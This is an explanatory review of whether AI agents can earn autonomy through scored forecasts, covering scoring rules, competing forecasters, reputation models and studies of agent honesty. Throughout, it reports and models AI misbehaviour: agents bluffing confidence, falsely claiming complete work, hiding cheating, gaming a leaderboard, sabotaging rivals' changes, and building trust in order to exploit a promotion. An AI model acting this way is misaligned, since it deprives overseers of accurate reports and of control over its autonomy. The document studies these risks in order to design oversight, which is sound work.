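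0.99 × (0.25 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.1875 / 0.01) = 0.4375.

If the agent says 20% instead of 50% for raising the cap, its expected total rises by (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.09. It can't offset this increase by influencing the choice, because the total doesn't depend on which option the overseer favours.

Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant gives more weight to the less likely ones, students have reason to work equally hard on all of them.

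The drawback is that the overseer must sometimes take an option that looks bad. The chance can be arbitrarily small, but not zero. Suppose the server agent makes 50 changes a day, and one option each time is to delete a backup. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the company would delete a backup about every 20 days. With a chance of 1 in a million, it would rarely delete one, but the forecast for that deletion would then count a million times, so the agent's score would depend almost entirely on whether a deletion had happened. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

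The method is therefore best kept for changes that are easy to reverse, such as raising the connection cap.

It also assumes that the expert wants only a good expected score, doesn't care which option the overseer takes, and can affect the result only through its advice. The server agent doesn't meet the last condition if it carries out the change itself, because it could forecast that the restart will fail and then make it fail.

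Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert for a recommendation and always following it. In their energy example, the company could pay the expert a share of the profit. The reward of one point for success minus the Brier score works similarly. The server agent would expect 0.25 from raising the cap and 0.0625 from the restart, so it would want the overseer to raise the cap. The overseer doesn't need to choose at random but must again specify what counts as success, and the agent has no particular reason to be accurate about the options it doesn't recommend.

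### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes that two or more agents forecast every option and compete on accuracy. With two agents, each one's score could be its rival's Brier score minus its own, so higher is better and the two scores add up to zero. If both make the same forecast for the chosen option, both get zero, however predictable the option was, so an agent gains nothing by steering the overseer towards a predictable option.

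In one version, the overseer takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. If one agent falsely forecasts 20% for raising the cap, the overseer uses its rival's 50% and raises the cap anyway. The first agent's expected loss to its rival is 0.09 points. If the agent instead exaggerates the restart's chance to 80%, the overseer chooses the restart, and the agent's expected loss is (0.80 − 0.25)², or about 0.30 points.

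Hudson proves that if all agents know the true probabilities, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The overseer takes the best option in every equilibrium. Both results also hold when the overseer averages two agents' forecasts, provided the overseer's preferences meet a mild condition. Among scoring rules that don't favor particular actions, outcomes or agents, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so Hudson considers honest advice unlikely to arise by accident.

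The agents may still be somewhat inaccurate about options that the overseer rejects. If those forecasts matter, the overseer can choose at random among the acceptable options and rule out the dangerous ones, which is an advantage over the method of Chen and colleagues.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded models for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Without competition, models became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. It was faster than removing the incentive to manipulate only when the two competing forecasts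 differed slightly. The mechanism can therefore work in training, but the test environment was far simpler than a company's servers.

The proof depends heavily on the agents having the same beliefs. Suppose both agents know that raising the cap has a 50% chance, but they disagree about the restart. The first knows its chance is 25%, while the second wrongly believes it is 60%. The overseer averages their forecasts. If the first agent is honest, the restart's average is 42.5%, so the overseer raises the cap and both agents score zero. If the first agent says 41% for the restart, the average becomes 50.5%, and the overseer chooses the restart. The first agent then expects to gain (0.60 − 0.25)² − (0.41 − 0.25)², or about 0.10, because its rival is more mistaken about the restart, but the company gets the worse option.

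Using two copies of the same model makes shared beliefs more likely, but it also makes collusion easier. If both copies falsely report 20% for raising the cap, the overseer chooses the restart and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. Either could gain 0.09 by deviating, and the proof relies on this incentive. Copies that reason alike may never deviate, especially if both would benefit from something outside the score, such as a promotion for the model they share. Agents that meet repeatedly could also punish one another for honesty. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes without colluding, as the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested did on most coding tasks.

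A zero-sum score is also a poor basis for promotion. Two excellent forecasters will each average about zero, and so will two terrible ones that make the same errors. The overseer would need an ordinary Brier score to tell the excellent pair from the terrible one. But if the overseer uses that score to promote agents, they again have a reason to steer.

Competition can encourage sabotage if a forecaster can affect the outcome. Suppose one agent gives a change a 97% chance of working. Its rival could say 1%, break the change, and gain about 0.94 points. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the forecasters away from the servers and have a separate agent make the changes. The forecasters' record would then be little evidence of whether the agent making the changes deserved more freedom.

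### Can a test expose a forecaster who knows nothing?

All of this gaming requires some knowledge of the tasks, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can also become well calibrated with no knowledge at all. A forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the sequence of events. Randomising is necessary because any rule without it fails on some sequence. For instance, the event might happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and fail to happen whenever it is 50% or more, so that every stated probability is far from the observed frequency.

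In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tracks how often the event followed each forecast. Since 0% can't have been too high and 100% can't have been too low, either some value has been exactly right or there are two neighbours, say 60% and 70%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with weighted odds. If the event happens, the error grows if the forecast was 60% and shrinks if it was 70%. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average, and over time the forecasts become calibrated to within roughly the spacing between values. The method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so an agent could make calibrated forecasts about server changes this way without knowing anything about servers.

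Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) instead recommends identifying experts by their Brier scores, which also reflect discrimination.

An agent can also score well by reusing another forecaster's predictions. Foster and Hart describe a simple procedure that groups events by the other forecaster's predictions, then replaces each prediction with the average result so far in its group. In the long run, the procedure matches the original forecaster's discrimination and removes the calibration error. An ignorant agent could apply it to a knowledgeable rival's forecasts and get a better Brier score than the rival. Competing agents should therefore submit their forecasts before they can see anyone else's.

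Changing the scoring rule doesn't expose the ignorant forecaster either. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score are also calibrated under every other bounded proper rule, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. It also shows that, in the long run, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well on average as they would have with any other fixed way of responding to each forecast. An overseer could therefore lose little by relying on the ignorant agent's probabilities and still learn almost nothing about which changes to inspect.

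Tests other than calibration tests have the same problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any test that takes a sequence of forecasts and results and returns a pass or a fail, whatever the results turn out to be. The only requirement is that the test should not reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

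The proof uses a minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a test passes true experts at least 95% of the time. A forecaster who knew the probabilities generating the results could report them and pass at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do essentially as well without knowing them, by choosing among forecasts at random. Shmaya later extended this to every "Borel" test, which includes practically any test someone could write down.

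These theorems apply only to a single forecaster who knows the test in advance and a tester who is unwilling to rule out any pattern of results. The minimax argument proves that a strategy exists but gives no practical way to compute it, and Foster and Vohra's guarantee holds only in the long run. There is little reason to think the server agent would use such a strategy. The theorems still show that passing a test is not, by itself, evidence of knowledge.

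One way to address this problem is to compare forecasters on the same events. A forecaster who knows the true probability p of each event will, on average, have a better Brier score than one who reports q, by the average of (q − p)². Randomising can't eliminate this gap, and the overseer can estimate the gap without knowing p. The gap between the earlier agents A and B was only 0.01, so the overseer would need both agents' forecasts for about 450 independent changes to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

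Another approach is to ask what the forecasts are for. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the literature on testing does not specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. The server agent's overseer would benefit by finding more faults, so they could inspect the 20 changes with the lowest forecasts and another 20 at random, then compare the number of faults in each group. An ignorant agent shouldn't do much better than chance, unless past results alone are enough to predict the next failure.

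### Keeping the scoring out of reach

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents and found in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored. An agent must therefore have no access to the system that scores its prediction log.

Letting an agent read the scores can be a problem even if it can't change them. In Smith's experiments with the DNA agent, a temporary leak let the agent read the study's leaderboard in two runs, and both times it submitted an exact copy of an earlier winner. Smith deleted all 36 runs from the affected period. The server agent still needs to know the scoring rule, because a proper rule rewards honesty only if the agent understands it. But it doesn't need to see other agents' forecasts or know which of its changes the overseer will inspect.

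Even a well-protected score can stop measuring what the overseer cares about. In one of Smith's runs, the agent kept improving its result on the test used to guide its work, but its algorithm's score on separate data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Smith expects that scoring the agent's predictions would create a second target of this kind, with no guaranteed connection to the quality of its work.

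### What the countermeasures leave unsolved

| Countermeasure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The overseer assigns tasks and writes the questions | Nobody asks about side effects that the overseer hasn't thought of |
| The agent earns points for success as well as accuracy | Someone must put a value on every result that matters |
| The overseer chooses among options at random | The most dangerous options are the ones nobody should test |
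| Forecasters compete for a zero-sum score | Shared errors and coordinated lies go unpunished |
| The overseer compares rival forecasters | The best of them may still not be good enough for more autonomy |
| The agent can't reach the scoring system | The agent can learn what earns a good score from its own results |

The incentive schemes also assume that the agent wants only a good score. If it values a promotion more than a few hundredths of a Brier point, it may misreport its forecasts even under a proper scoring rule.

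## Does the reward of more autonomy make an agent less honest?

Even under a proper scoring rule, an agent that gains from being used, approved or promoted has to weigh its score against what the overseer will do with the forecast.

Suppose the overseer lets the server agent make a change without review whenever it forecasts at least a 90% chance of success. The agent believes a particular change has an 80% chance, and the change will go ahead with or without review. Reporting 90% instead of 80% worsens its expected Brier score by (0.90 − 0.80)², or 0.01, so it will exaggerate if it values skipping the review at more than 0.01 points. An agent that values skipping review at B points will exaggerate by up to √B. If B is 0.04, it will report 90% for every change it believes has between a 70% and a 90% chance.

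An overseer with a long enough log could correct for the agent's average exaggeration. But the agent gave the same number to the changes with a 71% chance and those with an 89% chance, so the overseer could not tell them apart.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee for being used but is not scored on its forecasts. A user has two tasks, one after the other. For each task, the agent privately learns its true chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to delegate the task or do it without the agent.

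In the version used for the experiments, the agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. A finished task is worth 1 to the user. A user who does the task alone always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.50, for a net gain of 0.50. The agent charges 0.10 whether or not it succeeds, so delegating a task with success probability p gives an average net gain of p − 0.10. The user should therefore delegate when p is above 60%, which means delegating easy tasks and doing hard ones alone.

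The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever it expects will earn the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds only 20% easy. The same observation can improve the agent's reputation for one trait and damage its reputation for the other. For example, if strategic agents always claim high confidence, a report of low confidence proves the agent is honest but suggests it is less able.

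The user learns how well the agent performs only after delegating, just as the overseer can check the server agent's forecasts only after approving a change.

### Why honesty breaks down

If the user believes every report, they take high confidence to mean that the task is easy and blame any failure on the 15% chance of bad luck. That chance is the same for every type of agent, so the failure doesn't harm the agent's reputation. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing when it fails. Arghal and colleagues prove that, for this reason, full honesty is not an equilibrium on either task.

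On the second task, the agent has no future fees to protect, so it claims high confidence whenever that will get it hired. The user may still delegate. Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able. Then half of the tasks will be easy for the agent, and it will bluff on half of the hard ones, or a quarter of the total. Two out of three reports of high confidence are therefore true, and the task succeeds about 62% of the time, just above the 60% the user needs.

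On the first task, the agent must also consider how a failure would affect its reputation. If the user holds the same beliefs and expects every strategic agent to bluff, then after a high-confidence report followed by failure, the user lowers the probability that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%. A second high-confidence report would then imply only a 45% chance of success, so the user would stop delegating. The table shows how a strategic agent with a hard first task behaves when the user delegates only after a high-confidence report.

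| When the user would trust the agent again | What the agent reports |
|---|---|
| After a success or a failure | High confidence every time |
| After a success only | High confidence every time if this fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next one; otherwise, high confidence some of the time |
| After neither | High confidence every time if this fee is worth more to it than the next one; otherwise, high confidence some of the time |

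The agent has an 85% chance of failing a hard task, and so of losing the next fee. Even a patient agent bluffs some of the time, because if strategic agents never bluffed, the user would blame every failure on bad luck and agents would lose nothing by bluffing. The most trusted agent bluffs every time, since its reputation can survive a failure. This is a problem for any scheme based on track records, because a good record leads the user to see a failure as bad luck.

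Strategic agents can also under-report, claiming low confidence on easy tasks. This helps them only if the user treats low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest agents make that unlikely, because they always report high confidence on easy tasks. Strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user believes they outnumber honest agents and they also over-report on hard tasks. An overseer who thought most agents lied would probably not consider giving them more autonomy, so over-reporting seems the more practical concern.

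### How a language model played the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent on the first task. The prompt explained the payoffs, told the model that it was strategic and capable, and gave its true chance of success, so any false report would come from the incentives rather than a mistake about its own ability. The researchers created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

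The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, although the prompt stated that it would probably fail them. It reported easy tasks correctly 98% of the time. At the highest weight on the first fee, it bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicts it would always bluff.

The model seems to have held back from bluffing because it misjudged the user. When the user was certain to delegate after a report of high confidence, the model put the chance of this at 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when it would in fact receive all of it. When one report was better than the other by its own estimates, the model chose that report 95% of the time. A model that understood the user better might therefore bluff more.

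The model's bluffing rate on hard tasks also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across the five versions with a reported rate. The lowest rate came from the version with an instruction to work out the payoffs of both reports first.

In a second experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question twice, once when simply asked for its confidence and once as the agent in the game.

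| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, but almost two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers. The researchers could not establish why the game made the answers worse. The fall in discrimination would be a greater problem for an overseer. In the game, 56% of the model's confidence reports were exactly 100%, and these can't help an overseer decide which answers to check.

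### What the bluffing costs

The harm from bluffing depends heavily on how able the agent is. An able agent that finds 80 of 100 tasks easy saves the user 0.25 on each, so it would be worth 20 if it were honest. If it bluffs on 56% of the 20 hard tasks, it takes on about 11 that the user should have kept. The user loses 0.45 on each of these, or about 5 in total, which is a quarter of the benefit. A less able agent that finds only 20 tasks easy would be worth 5 if it were honest. If it bluffs on 56% of the other 80, the user loses about 20 and would be better off without it.

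Arghal and colleagues averaged such losses over both tasks and all 100 situations, with honest and strategic agents mixed in the proportions the user believed. A user who took reports at face value lost 68% of the gains that honest agents would have brought. Even a user who knew exactly how often strategic agents bluffed could have recovered only 29% of that loss, because true and false claims of high confidence look the same.

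The 68% figure depends on the assumption that strategic agents always bluff on the second task, as the theory predicts. The researchers didn't test the model on that task, which accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. They also applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt called it less able.

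Unlike the agent in the game, the server agent would have its forecasts scored, might not gain anything from being used, and could have hundreds of settled forecasts in its log, compared with at most two results in the game. An able agent that always claims an 85% chance succeeds on only 71% of its tasks, and an overseer would need about 50 results to have a good chance of noticing the difference. An overseer could therefore use a long log to detect crude bluffing, but couldn't tell from it whether the agent was lying or sincerely overconfident.

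### Building a reputation in order to spend it

A dishonest agent that behaves well throughout its probation is harder to catch. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building credibility by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise this line of research as showing that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust.

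*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a little doubt can be enough to make imitation worthwhile, though its example is about a reputation for toughness, not honesty. A monopolist faces a series of possible rivals and can fight each one that enters its market. Fighting costs more than giving way, so if everyone knew this, the monopolist would give way to the last rival, and therefore to the one before, and so on back to the first. In one numerical example, however, the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. Even a monopolist that doesn't enjoy fighting would then fight any rival that entered until only four remained, whether the series began with ten rivals or a thousand.

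As long as both types of monopolist would fight, the rivals learn nothing from a fight about which type they face, and the probability stays at 10%. Likewise, if an untrustworthy server agent would also forecast honestly until its promotion, even a perfect record leaves the overseer as unsure of the agent's motives as before. The record can still show that the agent is competent.

One response is to start with low stakes. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly set the stakes, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the equilibrium that Watson studies, they start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a version closer to setting autonomy levels, in which one side chooses the size of a project in each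 period and only the other side knows what it would gain from betrayal.

Starting an agent with little autonomy limits the damage from an early betrayal. The server agent's overseer would much rather discover that the agent is dishonest while it can change only timeouts than after giving it control of the backups. But an agent that waited until it controlled the backups to act dishonestly would pass the earlier test.

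### How a promotion can remove restraint

Suppose an agent values each future period of trust at 1 and discounts by 0.95, so that a benefit one period away is worth 95% of the same benefit now. If misconduct would end that trust permanently, it would lose

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19.

The agent therefore resists any single gain below 19. The server agent might make such a gain by diverting a payment or giving itself permanent access to a system. A promotion makes future trust more valuable, but it can increase the possible gain even faster. The table gives an invented example.

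| Autonomy level | Value of trust per period | Value of all future trust | Largest single gain | Does the agent resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every change | 1 | 19 | 5 | Yes |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | 2 | 38 | 30 | Yes |
| The agent acts unattended | 3 | 57 | 100 | No |

The agent has the same motives at every level, and it behaved well at the first two because the incentives there made that sensible. The prospect of promotion can even improve its behaviour. If an agent at the first level expects to move straight to the third in ten periods and take the gain of 100, waiting is worth about 67 to it now, so it would resist any smaller gain in the meantime. Without the expected promotion, it would resist only gains of up to 19.

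These figures assume that the overseer always detects misconduct. If the chance of detection is 20%, the agent's expected loss at the first level falls from 19 to 3.8, so it would misbehave for a gain of 5. The agent also has less reason to behave well if it expects to be replaced. With a 5% chance in each period that the company switches to another model, future trust is worth about 9. A known replacement date is worse, because the agent has no future trust to lose in its final period.

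An overseer should therefore consider both the agent's record and what each promotion would let it gain in a single step. In the table, keeping that gain below 57 would restore the agent's restraint at the third level. For the server agent, the overseer might cap the number of systems it can change in an hour or require a second approval before it grants access to anyone, including itself.

### Starting again under a new name

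An agent has less to lose if it can leave a bad reputation behind. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents sell services and a better reputation brings more business. An agent can act honestly and earn a fee on the business it handles, or it can take a share of the money customers have entrusted to it. After taking the money, it can continue with a damaged reputation or start again under a new name. Gatta and colleagues point to ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives agents a public identity and a record of ratings but doesn't tie each agent to a verified person or company.

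Since both the fees and the amount the agent could steal grow with its reputation, a better reputation can either strengthen or weaken its restraint. If reputations change very slowly, the temptation grows with reputation when

θ > f / (1 − β),

where θ is the share of business the agent could steal, f is its fee as a share of business, and β is its discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of all its fees from now on, per unit of business.

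In the paper's main simulations, θ is 0.70 and f is 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest. With a discount factor of 0.90, the fees are worth 0.60, and a better reputation makes theft more tempting. The effect reverses at about 0.914, so whether a good record encourages honesty or theft can depend on a small difference in patience that an overseer would find very hard to measure.

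In the simulations, forcing an agent to start again under a new name generally deterred theft more than letting it keep its old name with a lower rating. An agent that keeps its old name still gets business because of its long history, while one with a new name has to rebuild its reputation. New names weaken deterrence when they are easy to get and the agent can rebuild its reputation quickly.

A company controls the identity of its own server agent, so the agent can't simply register again. But the agent's vendor could withdraw a model with a bad record and sell a slightly altered version under another name. The company could guard against this by starting every new model at a low autonomy level and keeping a record of the vendor's earlier models.

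### Deposits and penalties

Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves. The deposit is proportional to the business the agent handles, so the penalty grows with the temptation. With the same values of θ and f, a discount factor of 0.90, and a cost of 3% per period for tying up the deposit, their formula implies that a better reputation again reduces temptation once the deposit exceeds about 14% of the business handled. If the agent ignored the future entirely, the deposit would have to be about 61% to make theft unprofitable at the highest level of business.

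Deposits also make honest work less profitable, because the agent can't use the money elsewhere. If tying up the money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to be dishonest for agents that handle a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a dishonest one, as long as honest work stays profitable. Larger deposits also lead honest agents to put less effort into service quality, because future business is worth less to them.

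The server agent has no money, so its vendor would have to provide the deposit. The deposit would give the vendor a reason to train and test the agent carefully, but it would affect the agent's choices only if that training made the agent avoid losing deposits.

### Do current models care about autonomy?

All of these models assume an agent that cares about future rewards, but current language models may have no lasting interest in autonomy. The server agent earns no fees, may remember nothing from one session to the next, and gains nothing obvious from a promotion. The model in the Confidence Game experiments did bluff, but its prompt had told it to maximise its payoff and described it as strategic, so the result is weak evidence about what it would do without those instructions.

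*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this objection. Groups of five AI agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. When all five agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, they broke their announcements in 0% of cases in one game and 62% in another. For GPT-5.2 the range was 15% to 97%, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 10% to 99%. This variation looks more like a response to each game than a fixed desire to deceive.

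Some of the broken announcements served no obvious purpose. In a game where diners split a bill, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive one. But in the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had usually described the deception beforehand in their private plans. An agent can therefore plan to mislead in a particular situation without a lasting aim.

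Training could also produce inflated forecasts in an agent that has no interest in autonomy. If a developer rewards the server agent for approved changes, and people mostly approve changes with forecasts above 90%, the agent will earn more reward when it happens to report 92% when an accurate forecast would be 80%. Training then makes similar reports more likely. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on human feedback led models to flatter or manipulate users.

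This argument is stronger for everyday exaggeration than for long-term deception. Rewarding an agent for each approval can teach it to inflate its forecasts, but gives it little practice at behaving well for months and then exploiting a promotion. To learn that from reward alone, the agent would need training that spanned the promotion and rewarded what it did afterwards. A capable model might instead work out such a plan from what it knows about its situation, and a company that repeatedly kept the models that won promotions might unintentionally select for models that plan this way.

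Developers can remove part of the problem by not using approvals as a training reward. An overseer can also test for exaggeration by adapting the mathematics experiment. The overseer would randomly divide similar changes into two groups, and tell the server agent that its forecasts decide whether it may act alone in the first group but have no effect on its autonomy in the second. If the agent's confidence is higher in the first group but its success rate isn't, the reward of autonomy is probably inflating its forecasts. The test works only if the agent believes the overseer about which forecasts count.

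## Can bad results be left out of the record?

An overseer can score only the entries that reach the log. Suppose the server agent makes 1,000 changes and 50 fail, a success rate of 95%. If 40 of the failures never reach the log, it will contain 950 successes in 960 changes, or 99%. Where failures are very harmful, even one omission matters. Under the earlier 1-in-10,000 standard, each logged failure means the agent needs about 17,000 more changes on its record. At 50 changes a day, leaving one failure out would get the agent promoted almost a year sooner.

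Several parties could keep bad results out of the record. The agent can act outside the log, abandon a run before it produces a result, or report unfinished work as finished. Its developer can test many versions and publish only the best score. The company that uses the agent can repair a fault by hand and never report it. These omissions make the record itself wrong, whereas an agent that picks easy tasks still leaves a true record of the tasks it did.

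### What agents leave out of their reports

The simplest way to fill in a log is to let the agent report its own results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' recorded actions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it should have run, and the user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

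Agents also fail to mention work they skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report the scope of their review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't disclose the gap, so 80% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. The researchers had also hidden defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review were about 1.8 times as likely to overlook one as agents that had seen all the files. The server agent could similarly claim to have checked every application that uses the order database when it had skipped some.

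Agents seem to disclose problems less often when they have cheated, which is when the overseer most needs to know. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 44 model versions, agents worked on tasks whose tests conflicted with their instructions. By the study's corrected estimates, agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of final reports when they had not cheated, compared with 51% when they had.

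An agent's admission of failure is probably more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the builders' own records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest that overseers should focus their checking on reported successes.

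A form with a space for unresolved problems may not help much. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave gpt-5.6-sol 100 logs in which a tool had accepted a query but never returned the results. The model had to answer a question that depended on those results and fill in a structured record with a section for anything still open. It mentioned the missing results in 29 of the records, compared with 5 when it used a shorter form that only listed findings. In 71 cases it wrote in the structured record that nothing remained open.

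Yet in a preliminary check, the model identified the missing data in all 110 logs when Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had failed to return data. A specific question such as "Has every query returned?" may therefore lead the server agent to report more than a box for "other issues" would.

### Can developers train agents to admit failure?

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write what they call confessions. Rocchia describes a confession as a self-report that follows the main answer, with training rewarding its honesty independently of that answer. In principle, the model then loses nothing by admitting that the answer was bad. That separation would be hard to maintain in a scheme for earning autonomy, because the overseer would want to use the confessions when deciding whether to promote the agent, and an admission could then prevent the promotion.

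Some evidence suggests that a habit of admitting mistakes carries over to other subjects. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors when asked. The models then also tended to admit to hidden objectives when questioned, although the training had covered only factual questions.

Later training can easily change how often a model admits its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already admitted many of its failures on arithmetic puzzles. They trained it further in 20 separate runs, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct answers. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, the researchers continued one run from its halfway point ten times, changing only the randomness in the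 model's later attempts. The resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest spread in eight such tests.

Feng and colleagues made the results more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers, though this lowered the success rate of the smallest models. Most of their experiments used models far smaller than those behind current agents. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that an updated model with the same benchmark score is as candid as the old one. The company could test this by giving each new version some tasks that it is known to fail and counting how often it admits failure.

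### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a vendor has 20 configurations of the server agent, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tries each on 50 tasks. On average, a configuration completes 40 tasks, but the best of the 20 will complete about 45, a score of 90%, through luck alone. The chance that at least one of the 20 completes 45 or more is 63%. A customer who sees only the best score might put that chance at 5%, which is correct for a single configuration.

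Selection improves prediction scores as well. Suppose each configuration makes 100 changes with a true success rate of 90%, and always forecasts 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09, but the best of 20 configurations will score about 0.05 by luck alone. That improvement is four times the gap between the earlier agents A and B.

When someone tests the chosen configuration again on 50 new tasks, its expected score is back to 80%. A company should therefore start a new record in its own shadow mode and treat the vendor's published record mainly as a reason to begin the trial.

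*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The site's operators let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

To measure how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference could be due to chance, but a developer who could discard the lower score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on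 the leaderboard, though the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on whether they think the leaderboard is fair. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish the score of every version submitted and limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

Outsiders can correct for selection only if they know how much testing took place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed some of the scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publication. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also pointed out that OpenAI's technical document for the model omitted the number of test items in an internal benchmark for false statements. Neither fact shows that OpenAI hid worse results. But a company choosing a server agent would need to ask the vendor how many versions it tried, on how many tasks, and how the other versions did. The company would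 also need to ask about earlier models that the vendor has retired or renamed.

### Incidents that nobody reports

The company that uses the agent can also leave bad results out, by accident or on purpose. An engineer may fix a billing fault and close the ticket without connecting it to the agent's change. A manager who argued for the agent's promotion may prefer to blame the network. After one of its self-driving taxis dragged a pedestrian, Cruise left the dragging out of an official report. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies fail to report faults caused by agents, so a vendor that builds a record from customers' reports can't tell how many are missing.

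Records can be incomplete even when people are trying to disclose everything. In July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

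The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

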